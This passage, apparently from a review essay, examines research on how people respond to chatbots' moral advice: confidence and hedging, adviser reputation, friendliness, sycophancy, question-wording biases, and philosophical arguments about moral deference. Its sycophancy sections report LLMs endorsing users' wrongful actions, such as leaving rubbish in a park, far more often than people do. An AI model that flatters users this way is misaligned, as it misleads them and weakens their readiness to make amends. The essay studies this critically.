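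More detail about uncertainty doesn't always make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical questions and an LLM's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The other groups saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or shading that marked uncertain words.

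People who saw shaded words agreed with the LLM more often than those who saw no uncertainty information (73.0% against 67.4%). Those who saw the diagram clicked on the LLM's sources for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7%, and searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer's reliability without leaving the page. If so, it didn't help them much, since accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences.

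People also interpret hedges differently in different languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, asked bilingual people whether they would rely on an AI's answer to a hard geography question or look it up. The same people were more likely to disregard a hedge in Japanese than in English, perhaps because Japanese speakers routinely hedge more, so a hedge could be taken as ordinary politeness.

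Rathi and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that people rely on plain answers, with no expression of confidence, even more than on emphatically confident ones. This matters for moral advice because "keep your promise" already sounds confident, so removing words such as "definitely" would not make it tentative.

On factual questions, researchers can check whether a model's confidence is justified. When Rathi and colleagues had GPT-4o answer multiple-choice questions and express its confidence, about 15% of its strongly worded answers were wrong. Researchers can't calculate such a figure for moral advice without first agreeing on which advice is wrong.

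### How sure do chatbots sound about right and wrong?

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared how LLMs and people decide which of two patients should get a kidney, a question with no agreed answer. The patients differ in age, how much they drink or how many family members depend on them. Earlier studies had put such cases to hundreds of people. The researchers gave 14 of these cases to LLMs from 2024 and 2025, 60 times each.

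On average, about 17% of people chose the patient whom most others had rejected. The LLMs departed from their own usual choice less often, in 0.2% to 6% of answers, depending on the model. They agreed with people when one patient was better placed on every count, but in cases designed to be controversial, most models often chose the patient most people had rejected.

In another version, the LLMs could flip a coin instead of choosing. People used this option fairly evenly across the cases, but the models hardly ever used it. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku used it the most of any model, but still far less than people did. Replacing the coin with options such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference.

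Asking one model the same question 60 times is more like questioning one person 60 times than polling 60 people. A person with firm views would also give the same answer each time, so the model's consistency doesn't by itself show overconfidence. Dickerson and colleagues reply that many people consult the same model, so the relevant comparison is between the answers those people receive and the views that people hold. That is a good reason to worry about a chatbot reducing disagreement in a population, but it doesn't show that the chatbot sounds too sure to any one user.

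The coin is also an imperfect measure of uncertainty. In a university news article, *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), Hosseini suggests that people may avoid choosing because they don't want to be responsible for the outcome. Others may be certain that a coin is the fairest way to decide between two people with equal claims.

The models had to pick an option in a fixed format, which also doesn't show how a chatbot words its advice in conversation. An LLM that picks the same patient every time might still discuss the case cautiously, as the AI did in Babin and Chauhan's cooperation games. Park and colleagues had six LLMs, including some from 2025 and 2026, explain their verdicts on moral scenarios. Expressions of certainty such as "definitely" appeared in roughly 35–50% of the explanations, and hedges in 24–48%. Some prompts had asked for a level of certainty, so these figures may not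 reflect ordinary use, but they don't suggest that models always sound certain.

### What could confidence track?

Calibration is the match between how confident an adviser sounds and how often it is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days for which they gave an 80% chance of rain. More generally, for every level of confidence *c*:

share of answers that are right, among those given with confidence *c* = *c*

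A developer can't score a chatbot's moral advice as they would score its answers to trivia questions. People who think there are moral facts have no agreed way to measure what share of the advice is correct, and people who think there are none may deny that such a share exists.

A chatbot could instead report how much informed people disagree. If 83 in 100 of them would give the kidney to the younger patient, it could recommend this and add that about one in six would disagree. Researchers can check such a claim. But it measures consensus, and a consensus can be wrong, as when most people in some societies accepted slavery. Someone must also decide who counts as informed. The participants in the kidney studies had no specified medical training and came mostly from Western, educated, wealthy countries.

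Another is the stability of the model's verdict. A developer could ask the same question in many ways and have the chatbot sound confident only if the answer stays the same. This test would have revealed ChatGPT's inconsistency in 2022, when it argued for both sides of the trolley problem depending on the wording. But a stable verdict doesn't necessarily deserve confidence. The kidney models would have passed a simple repetition test almost perfectly, even on cases that divide people.

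Separating moral uncertainty from factual uncertainty seems more promising. Advice about the laptop depends partly on a prediction about whether the uncle would mind, which could be wrong. A chatbot can say that it doesn't know how the uncle would react, and separately that thoughtful people disagree about how much someone should give up to keep a promise. A single "I'm not sure" doesn't distinguish the two, though talking to the uncle can resolve only the factual uncertainty.

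Training a model to express indecision at the right times may be difficult. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller LLMs on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, who sometimes chose to flip a coin instead of picking an option. None of the models chose the coin flip before training. Afterwards they often did, but more than 60% of their coin flips came where the person had picked an option, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had chosen to flip a coin.

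These figures are weaker evidence against the models than they appear, because the models received no information about whose decision they were predicting. Even a model that could predict exactly how often people in general hesitate over a case could not predict which individuals would. A fairer test would check whether the models flipped coins most often on the cases where most people did.

### An adviser with a bad record

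Authority belongs to the adviser, unlike confidence, which belongs to a particular answer. The second study by Landes and colleagues tested whether people follow moral advice less when the AI giving it has just proved incompetent.

The 490 participants believed they were helping to test the chatbot AdviceAI. They asked it two questions of their own about problems someone might face, and saw its advice on one of the filler dilemmas. The researchers had instructed the underlying LLM to be useful to half of the participants and to give the other half advice that looked useful but wasn't. One person in the second group asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share of a project. AdviceAI recommended an anthem to suit the project's mood, daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant.

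Everyone then saw one of the sensible texts from the first study, presented as AdviceAI's altruistic or self-interested advice on the laptop or used-car case.

Before the final dilemma, participants who had received bad answers from AdviceAI rated the quality of its advice at −33.4 on a scale from −50 to 50, compared with 38.0 among those who had received good answers. At the end of the study they still trusted it less and said they were less willing to follow its advice, but the advice changed their judgments as much as it changed those of the other group.

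The reported statistics imply that the altruistic and self-interested texts moved participants about 24 points apart on the 100-point scale if they had received good answers, and about 29 points apart if they had received bad ones. The margin of error on this 5-point difference is about 10 points either way, so a bad record might have reduced the advice's influence by up to about 5 points, or increased it. This is much better evidence than a finding of no significant difference, because it rules out the possibility that incompetence reduced AdviceAI's influence by even a quarter.

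AdviceAI's influence did not fall along with its reputation, as it should have if people were deferring to it as an authority. Landes and colleagues recognise two possible explanations. Participants may have been convinced by the arguments, which are equally good whoever gives them, or they may have deferred because the particular advice looked sensible. Their third study favours the second explanation, because a bare recommendation worked about as well as one with an argument.

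However, the third study used only the competent version of AdviceAI. People may accept a verdict without reasons from a chatbot that has been helpful, but demand reasons from one that has just given bad advice. Either a good reputation or good reasons could then be enough for people to defer, so an experiment that removed only one of them would find no effect. To test this, researchers would have to give some people a verdict without reasons from the incompetent version.

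The final advice may also have improved participants' opinion of AdviceAI. After reading it, participants in the low-quality group rated the quality of AdviceAI's advice at 0.6, up from −33.4 earlier. They may have concluded that it was better on moral questions than on office problems, or that it had improved. This makes the result more realistic, since chatbots do give good answers after bad ones. But it means the study didn't test advice from a source that people still considered useless while they were deciding.

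### An algorithm trained on criminals

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022), in *Zombies in the Loop?*, came closer to testing authority alone, because their advisers gave verdicts without arguments. They ran three experiments in March 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and analysed answers from 1,593 US residents who passed a comprehension check. Each participant played a recruiter choosing between a friend and a better-qualified stranger, a prosecutor deciding whose firm to raid, or a health official deciding who gets a place on a kidney waiting list. An adviser told the participant that favouring the friend was either ethically acceptable or unacceptable.

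In the first experiment, participants were told that the adviser was either an impartial person or an algorithm that imitated the judgments of impartial people. Advice in the friend's favour moved participants about 16 points towards the friend on a 100-point scale when it came from the person, and about 13 when it came from the algorithm. In the second experiment, participants were told that nobody knew what the algorithm based its advice on, but the advice still moved them by about 11 points.

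The third experiment replaced the impartial people with convicted criminals. Advice from a convicted criminal had no detectable effect, but advice from an algorithm that imitated convicted criminals' judgments still influenced people.

The human result shows that this kind of experiment can detect a loss of authority. It also makes it less likely that participants simply follow whatever advice researchers give them, since they could have followed the criminal's.

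Krügel and colleagues suggest that the algorithm kept its influence because participants found it convenient to trust an adviser that relieved them of a hard choice, and so ignored reasons for doubt. They later gave a similar explanation for the bridge experiment. But a human criminal could have provided the same relief, so this doesn't explain why only the human lost influence. Participants may not have realised that an algorithm would pick up the flaws of the people it learned from, or they may have assumed that someone had checked it before offering it for ethical advice. The first possibility would support the remedy that Krügel and colleagues proposed at the time, teaching people more about digital technology, but they concluded in their 2026 paper that this would not be enough.

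The comparison with the human criminal is imperfect because the researchers collected the data on the algorithm first and on the criminal afterwards, so participants were not randomly assigned to one or the other. Krügel and colleagues also acknowledge that a criminal may know what is right and do something else. The evidence that people followed an unexplained algorithm about as much as one modelled on impartial people is fairly weak, because the difference was about 2 points with a margin of error of about 10.

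A convicted criminal is also discredited for presumably having done wrong, whereas an incompetent chatbot is discredited for having talked nonsense. No experiment covered so far has tested the effect of telling people that a chatbot has given harmful moral advice in the past, or that the company behind it profits from a particular answer. Either piece of information might matter more than advice about potted plants.

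### Borrowed authority

A chatbot can also claim authority by mentioning experts or research in its answer. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked for such language in about 369,000 real exchanges with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity in which a user replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. The chatbot's answer invoked research, experts or some other outside authority in 31.9% of these exchanges, but included a written web address in only 1.33%. The first figure is approximate because software searched for set phrases and could have counted some that were not appeals to authority.

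In about 29% of these exchanges, the user's next message asked for support or disputed the answer. Users did both more often when the chatbot expressed uncertainty, and the link was slightly stronger for asking for support. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that people report fewer errors when the wording is confident. But chatbots hedge more on some questions than on others, so the uncertainty may not have caused the extra checking. Few of the conversations were about ethics.

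Researchers could easily test such appeals on moral questions by adding "most ethicists agree" to the advice to keep the promise and seeing whether it moves people further. If it did, it would be hard to tell whether people were deferring to the chatbot or to the ethicists. It would also matter whether the claim was true, because a real consensus among people who have thought hard about a question might deserve some weight.

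### Do confidence and authority work differently?

The results for AI advisers fit the idea that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and think little about who gives it. A confident tone could make a weak argument seem good enough, while a bad reputation would matter little once the advice looked sensible. This would explain why confident wording affected error reports without changing trust, and why incompetence reduced trust but didn't change the AI's influence.

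People disregarded the criminal's advice even though it contained no obvious mistake, which is harder to explain. Perhaps they judge a human adviser's character but assess a machine's output more as they would a document, by what it says. Or perhaps most people have a clearer idea of an untrustworthy person than of an untrustworthy algorithm. Few people had much experience of AI advice in 2021, and those who have since seen chatbots make things up may react differently.

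None of these experiments gave people the same moral advice in hedged and confident versions and measured how far their judgments moved.

An experiment could use the laptop case and record people's judgments before and after they read the advice. Some people would read that the seller should definitely keep the promise, some that it may be better to keep it, and some that thoughtful people disagree but keeping it seems better. Other groups would read the same three versions of the advice to sell online. If hedging makes advice weaker, the two hedged versions should change judgments less than the definite one, whichever action they recommend. If people take hedging as a sign of honesty or careful thought, it could make the advice more persuasive, and a rule requiring chatbots to hedge on moral questions would then have the opposite of its intended effect.

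## What if the advice is friendly, agrees with the user, or follows the wording of the question?

Friendliness alone seems to have little effect on people's moral judgments, but agreement has more. People are surer that they were in the right, and less willing to make amends, when a chatbot takes their side than when it criticises them. The wording of the question can affect the advice itself, because a chatbot may recommend opposite actions when users describe the same choice in different words.

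### Friendliness

*New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao with 447 people in China. Each participant first spent about six minutes talking to a chatbot about stress. The chatbot was warm with some participants, using emojis and expressions of care, and formal and efficient with others. Participants then read a dilemma that involved either life and death or less serious harm, and the chatbot gave a prewritten utilitarian or deontological answer.

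Style alone had little effect on whether participants thought the chatbot capable of moral choices or moral feelings. Participants tended to find the warm chatbot more caring and trustworthy when the stakes were low, but they credited the formal one with more moral capacity when lives were at stake, particularly if it gave utilitarian advice. Zhang suggests that people want to see careful reasoning behind a recommendation that involves a hard trade-off.

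The experiment had eight groups of about 56 people, one for each combination of two styles, two kinds of advice and two levels of severity. Those groups are too small to establish a pattern that depends on all three features, so the experiment needs repeating. Participants rated only the chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show whether its style changed what they thought about the dilemma.

A chatty manner had a clearer effect in an experiment on health information. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were testing a new AI health assistant, which gave all of them false information. One of its claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). In the chatty version, the assistant greeted people, made small talk, remembered details from earlier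 in the chat and displayed its answers letter by letter, as if typing. People who saw this version trusted it more. According to the Russian newspaper *Vek* (2026), they were less likely to see it as cold and mechanical, but they did not think it more accurate or objective.

The two results may be compatible, because both of Zhang and Zhao's chatbots held a long conversation and differed only in warmth. Perhaps a machine has to seem conversational before people trust it, and extra warmth then adds little. It also matters that one experiment was about facts, which people can check. Liao and Sundar gave some participants a button to check the assistant's claims, and those who used it found the claims less credible. Only 61 of the 122 people who were free to skip the check clicked the button.

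Neither experiment measured whether friendliness changes moral judgments, but one in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did. In that experiment, 804 people in the US imagined being in a conflict with someone and read a reply about their conduct, written in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. The style did not significantly change how far they thought they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. It could still have a small effect, since the margin of error was probably about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. Whether the reply took their side had a larger effect, changing how far they thought they were in the right by about 2 points.

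### How often chatbots take the user's side

Researchers used to measure sycophancy mostly as agreement with explicit claims, such as that Nice is the capital of France. Cheng and colleagues argue that this misses a lot, because a chatbot can contradict people and still tell them what they want to hear. Someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" might be pleased to read that they did what was right for them. Cheng and colleagues therefore measured how often a reply endorses what the user has done or plans to do:

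action endorsement rate = replies that explicitly endorse the action / (replies that explicitly endorse it + replies that explicitly do not)

Researchers gave three sets of prompts to 11 LLMs, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, and used another LLM to classify the replies.

- On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models' average rate was 48% higher than that of human advisers. This seems to mean 48 percentage points above a human rate of 39%.
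- The second set was 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In all of these posts the forum had voted that they were. The models sided with them 51% of the time.
- The third set was 6,560 statements describing harmful actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. The average rate was 47%.

The Decoder describes one of the Reddit posts, in which someone had left their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

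The human rate for the Reddit posts is zero because Cheng and colleagues selected posts that the forum had condemned, so any adviser who disagreed with the forum even once would have scored higher. The endorsement rate for harmful actions excludes replies that took no explicit side. A typical model took a side in only 1,432 of the 6,560 cases, so it explicitly endorsed the harmful action in about a tenth of all its replies. But Cheng and colleagues found that people often interpret a neutral reply as approval.

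### Do people flatter less?

Maier and colleagues object that the human responses in this comparison came overwhelmingly from Reddit, where people tend to be argumentative. Chatbots might look sycophantic compared with Reddit users but quite normal compared with a friend. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University made a similar point in a letter to *Science*, quoted in Simanaitis's *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), and added that humans are also likely to be sycophantic.

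In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* (2026), Cheng and colleagues reply to Meng that no single comparison is right, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. They chose outsiders with no stake in the conflict as their comparison because people often see a chatbot as a neutral outsider. They also got the same result when they replaced Reddit's judgments with those of paid online participants.

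The donation experiment by Maier and colleagues offers a better comparison, because people and an LLM advised on the same decision in the same kind of chat. Maier and colleagues used Cheng and colleagues' classification and found that 87% of the LLM advisers affirmed the person's plan, compared with 47% of the human advisers. The people receiving the advice noticed the difference, rating the LLM at 5.68 and the humans at 4.81 on a seven-point scale of how much the adviser had agreed with and reassured them. The experiment used a 2026 model, so the problem is not limited to the older models that Cheng and colleagues tested.

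This answers the objection about Reddit, but it doesn't show that people are franker than chatbots. Only 3% of the human advisers challenged the plan, and none of the LLM advisers did. About half of the humans were neutral or off topic. The 87% also includes implicit affirmation, such as building advice on the plan, so an adviser who engages with the question will score higher than one who types only a few words, as many of the humans did. There was also little to challenge, since few people think it wrong to keep some of a lottery prize. A matched chat about something the person had done wrong would be a harder test of both humans and LLMs.

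People don't seem to think worse of an adviser for agreeing with them. Participants who thought the adviser had agreed with them more tended to find it less manipulative, whether it was an LLM or a human (correlations of about −0.4 for both). However, donations did not detectably differ between the groups.

### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues tested the effects of sycophancy in three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person in their position to be in the wrong and GPT-4o had not. They then read a reply that endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an LLM for eight rounds. The researchers set up the LLM either to endorse people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do,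 or not to. All participants then rated how far they were in the right, and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

These are the differences between people who got endorsement and people who got criticism, in points on a seven-point scale:

| Conflict | Participants | Being in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined, with replies in a warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
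| Imagined, with replies attributed to an AI or a person | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people knew the facts and had already made up their minds, but still well beyond chance. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. Writing a message is closer to actual behaviour than giving a rating, although it is much easier than apologising in person.

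None of the experiments included a group that received neutral advice or no advice. The paper's title attributes the difference to sycophancy, but criticism could have made people more contrite while endorsement had no effect. Both endorsement and criticism probably had some effect.

It is also unclear whether agreeing with the user makes advice more persuasive. On a 100-point scale, the 1.04-point difference in the live chats would be about 17 points, between the effects Landes and colleagues found in their first two studies of everyday dilemmas. Participants in those studies read one-sided advice about situations they had no part in, so the ordinary influence of one-sided advice might explain most of what Cheng and colleagues found. To find out, researchers could show the same reply to the person who acted and to an uninvolved reader. If it shifted the involved person's judgment more than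 the reader's, flattery would explain part of the effect.

Agreement did raise people's opinion of the adviser. After the live chats, those who had received endorsement rated the LLM's competence and integrity a little over 0.4 points higher than those who had received criticism, and rated their likelihood of using it again about 0.6 points higher. Cheng and colleagues worry that this gives developers a reason to keep their models sycophantic, particularly when training them on users' ratings.

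Participants rated the reply higher when they believed a person had written it, and they rated the supposed human's integrity about 1.1 points higher than the AI's. But the label did not detectably change how much endorsement or criticism affected their view of the conflict. Most of the experiments on source labels found the same pattern.

Participants who thought the adviser was objective were the most affected by whether it took their side. This may be because people give more weight to praise from a neutral party. But the researchers did not assign people to see the adviser as objective, and people who accept a flattering verdict have a motive to call the adviser fair. Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "honest".

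Endorsing replies were also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's perspective. Some of the influence may therefore come from what the reply leaves out. A seller who hears only about the extra $100 has less reason to think about the uncle, even if they give the chatbot's verdict no weight.

### Can you defer to someone who agrees with you?

Deferring means adopting a view, so people can't defer on a view they already hold. For example, someone who is already certain that selling a laptop online is fine has not deferred when a chatbot agrees.

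Most people who ask are less certain than that. Suppose the seller thinks it is probably fine to sell online, and feels sure of it after the chatbot agrees. If the seller became more confident because the chatbot agreed, the seller deferred about how sure to be, even though the verdict stayed the same. This is probably the usual form of deference to a sycophantic adviser. Maier and colleagues distinguish people who ask what they should do from people who ask whether their own plan is good. The second question encourages this kind of deference.

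How much confidence should the seller gain? That depends on how often the chatbot endorses people who are in the wrong:

odds of being right after an endorsement = odds before × (endorsement rate when the user is right / endorsement rate when the user is wrong)

In an invented example, the seller starts at even odds. A frank friend endorses 90% of the things people are right to do and 10% of the things they are wrong to do. If the friend approves, the odds become 9 to 1, so the seller should be 90% sure. A chatbot that also endorses 90% of right actions, but 50% of wrong ones, should leave the seller only about 64% sure. And if it endorses everything, its approval should make no difference. (The calculation assumes there is some standard of being right, such as what informed people would conclude.)

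Becoming more confident when an adviser agrees can be reasonable, but it is a mistake to give a sycophantic chatbot's approval as much weight as a frank friend's. People who believe the chatbot is objective are likely to make this mistake.

People sometimes ask for advice to get an excuse, not to find out whether they are right. Leib and colleagues suggested that advice to lie about a die roll works as an excuse, and a chatbot's approval could do the same for someone who has already decided not to apologise. If so, that person's opinion of the chatbot's moral judgment may hardly matter.

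### How the question changes the answer

Users also affect the advice through their choice of words, usually without realising it. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares LLMs with people on realistic dilemmas. Dolan (2025) describes its four studies in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. In the first, 285 people in the US and four LLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, answered 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices, and nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. The LLMs were more altruistic than people on the group problems, but on the moral dilemmas they were more likely to recommend doing nothing, even when acting would help more people.

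The second study, with 474 new participants, reworded the dilemmas so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings but the choice stayed the same. The LLMs tended to answer "no" either way, but people did not. The third study found the same two tendencies in everyday dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names GPT-4o as an exception to the tendency to answer "no".

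An example from 404 Media shows how this can reverse the advice. You are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. You could ask a chatbot either of two questions:

1. Should I leave the call to help?
2. Should I stay on the call rather than help?

Answering "no" to the first question means staying on the call, and answering "no" to the second means helping. Suppose a model would recommend helping 60% of the time if the wording had no effect, and its preference for "no" shifts 20% of its answers. It then recommends helping 40% of the time when you ask the first question and 80% when you ask the second. Its usual advice changes from staying to helping, even though the roommate's situation is the same. A preference for inaction would instead favour staying on the call whichever question you ask.

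Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that LLMs' answers were highly sensitive to changes as minor as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that some earlier findings about LLMs' moral views do not hold, because the way researchers presented the options affected the answers.

The preference for "no" could also explain part of the sycophancy result. On r/AmITheAsshole, "no" is the flattering answer, and GPT-4o's reply about the rubbish in the park began with it. Asking models "Was I right to do this?" would separate this preference from flattery, because the flattering answer would then be "yes". This explanation fits the general requests for advice less well, because they were open-ended.

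Both tendencies may come from how developers turn a language model into a chatbot. In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version its developer had trained further as a chatbot strongly favoured inaction and "no". The version without this training did not, and neither did one that other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. Maier, a co-author, concludes that training a model on how much people like its replies is not enough to detect or prevent such biases. A user rating a single reply can't see that a reworded question would have produced the opposite one.

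### Existing and new policies

A chatbot's advice can also depend on which option is already in place. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a study by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo. In one of their prompts, a political staffer asks whether to make wind turbines pause during bird migration, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%, and the chatbot advises against it. In a matching prompt, the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it. The same chatbot advises keeping it.

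The researchers wrote 24 scenarios of this kind, which set climate goals against animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedom or equality. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% and presented every version both as a new policy and as an existing one. Across 28,800 answers, six chatbots backed the policy about 70% of the time when it was described as existing and about 34% when it was described as new. Two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern, so this sensitivity to wording extends beyond the 2024 models that Cheung and colleagues tested.

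The study also reports that the odds of a recommendation to go ahead were 7.5 times higher for existing policies. That sounds more dramatic than a doubling from 34% to 70%, but odds ratios generally look larger than ratios of percentages. (The two percentages on their own give an odds ratio of about 4.5, so the higher figure presumably comes from a statistical model that compares like with like.)

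Some preference for existing policies is reasonable, since people may have made plans around them and repealing a policy has drawbacks of its own. But a human adviser would normally give those reasons and say how much they count for, whereas a staffer who asks the chatbot only one of the two questions can't tell that the answer depends on them. The turbine example also doesn't separate a preference for the status quo from a preference for "no", since the chatbot answers "no" both to introducing the pause and to repealing it. The researchers found no strong sign of status quo bias when they asked for recipes or advice on home heating.

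### Does the wording reach people's judgments?

Cheung and colleagues tested only the advice, and Maier told Dolan that its effect on users is still an open question. The experiments on influence allow a rough estimate. Suppose that rewording the question about the roommate raises the share of replies that recommend helping from 40% to 80%, as in the example above. Suppose also that people are 25 percentage points more likely to help when a chatbot recommends helping than when it recommends staying. The rewording would then raise the share of people who help by 0.4 × 25, or 10 percentage points.

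The real figure could be lower, because people who phrase a question in a certain way may already lean towards one answer and discount the other. It could also be higher if chatbots respond to that lean by agreeing with it. An experiment could settle this by assigning people to ask one question or the other, showing them whatever the chatbot answers, and recording what they decide.

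## Is it wrong to defer to an AI about right and wrong?

Most philosophers who object to moral deference treat it as second best but accept that people should sometimes defer. They disagree with its defenders about what a person loses by deferring and how much the loss matters. When the adviser is an AI, people also have to judge whether it deserves any trust.

### The puzzle about eating meat

Suppose someone believes that eating meat is wrong only because an expert told them so. Many philosophers find this odd. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, points out that nobody minds if people take a friend's word on whether animals can suffer, or if they listen to a friend's argument against eating meat and assess it for themselves. Only taking the moral verdict itself on trust seems odd. But if the friend is reliable, people gain knowledge this way, and it is hard to see why they should turn it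 down.

*A plea for moral deference* rejects the objection that there are no moral experts. Hills replies that people only need an adviser who is right about the question at hand, not about everything. General doubts about moral knowledge don't explain why deferring would be wrong either, because they apply just as much to the judgments people make on their own.

In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines an app that answers moral questions as dependably as a map app gives directions. Relying on the map app seems fine, but something seems wrong with a person who settles every moral question by looking it up. Since the moral app is reliable, the risk of a wrong answer can't fully explain the unease.

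Howell distinguishes several kinds of deference, and all of these could occur in the laptop case:

- Empirical deference: the seller takes the chatbot's word that the uncle won't mind, then makes the moral judgment alone.
- Derivative deference: the seller cares about both family and money, and lets the chatbot work out which should win here.
- Foundational deference: the seller sees nothing wrong with breaking promises, but accepts from the chatbot that it is wrong.

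Howell considers empirical deference mostly harmless and foundational deference the most troubling. Most people who ask about the laptop presumably already think that promises matter, so their deference would usually be derivative.

### What a bare verdict leaves out

Hills argues that people who defer may know that something is wrong without understanding why. Hills treats understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why the seller should keep the promise can follow an explanation, give one in their own words, and draw the conclusion from the reasons, and can do the same in similar cases. A seller who has read only "keep your promise" may not know whether the answer changes if the uncle has already bought another laptop.

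Hills also thinks understanding affects how much credit people deserve. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone said it was right does the right thing, and may have good motives, but isn't responding to what makes it right.

Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, replies that advisers can pass on reasons as well as verdicts, for example by saying that an action is wrong because it is cruel. People learn physics from textbooks much the same way. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that people can gain moral understanding from testimony when the exchange is cooperative. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a blog post responding to Hills, points out that even if relying on a verdict isn't ideal, people wouldn't necessarily understand more by ignoring it. That seems right, since the seller can take the advice and still think about the reasons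 afterwards.

The argument from understanding seems weaker when more is at stake. Suppose an official must decide today which of two patients gets the only available kidney. An experienced colleague says it should go to the younger one, but has no time to explain. If the official follows this advice, they can't justify the decision to the other patient's family, and they may not know what to do when the next two patients differ slightly. These are real problems, but they seem less serious than giving the kidney to the wrong person.

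Hills can accept this. She compares moral judgment to drinking in moderation. A temperate person would have one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop at one should not imitate them. Similarly, some people should practise judging for themselves, while others would do better to find a good adviser and follow their advice.

### Character, authenticity and skill

Howell thinks a lack of understanding is only part of the problem with moral deference, and invents two characters to show this. Urkel can explain and apply any moral theory but has no moral feelings, so he has to look up whether causing needless pain is bad. Ursula is poor at explaining herself, but she reliably does the right thing and feels appropriately about it. She has something admirable that Urkel lacks, even though he understands more.

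Howell thinks virtue requires beliefs, feelings and motives that fit together, and a belief taken on trust can remain disconnected from the rest. For example, the seller might keep the promise on a chatbot's advice but resent the uncle for it. Howell faults the person rather than the act, and accepts that people who can't easily find out what is right by themselves should perhaps almost always defer. Hills objects that a gut feeling can be just as isolated from a person's other beliefs, and that trusting a good adviser could be a first step towards a more integrated character.

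Crisp (2014), in *Moral testimony pessimism*, argues that relying on other people's moral verdicts is regrettable, though not always wrong on balance. One of Crisp's arguments is that deferring conflicts with practical wisdom, roughly the ability to see what a situation requires. Crisp also thinks deferring may show a lack of full autonomy. Howell is less convinced by the autonomy argument, because a person can freely choose to defer and then freely choose whether to act on the answer. Landes and colleagues mention a related objection from Brick (2024), that people who defer are being inauthentic.

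These objections are somewhat persuasive in the laptop case, because the uncle would probably rather have a relative who cares about the promise than one who keeps it because a chatbot said to. They are much less persuasive in the kidney case, where the patients need a correct and impartial decision and have little reason to care whether it expresses the official's character.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2015) warns of moral deskilling, in which people who hand their moral problems to technology gradually lose the ability to solve them. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) applies this worry to AI advisers, comparing the loss of moral skill to the way people who constantly navigate by GPS get worse at finding their way. It argues that moral skill, unlike map reading, is valuable in itself.

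But GPS is only an analogy, and other examples suggest the opposite. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai also cite a finding that professional Go players improved after seeing how an AI plays. Sliwa gives the example of a trainee doctor who learns to read X-rays partly by asking a supervisor about the difficult ones. Advice probably builds skill when people try to answer first and then compare, and erodes it when they stop trying. Asking once about a laptop can do little damage, but an official who defers on every kidney decision might eventually be unable to recognise a bad recommendation.

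### Gambling with other people's interests

In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch argues that people have a duty to minimise their risk of acting wrongly, at least when all else is equal. If someone else is more likely to be right, this duty can make deferring admirable or even obligatory. In an invented example, officials who allocate kidneys choose the right patient 70% of the time when they decide for themselves, while an experienced colleague chooses correctly 90% of the time. Over 100 decisions, officials who refuse to defer would give about 20 more kidneys to the wrong patient. It is hard to justify those extra mistakes on the grounds that deciding for themselves helps the officials develop morally.

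The argument is much weaker in the laptop case, even with the same percentages, because a mistake means a disappointed uncle or a loss of $100. The seller will also face many more decisions about promises, so practice in making them has some value.

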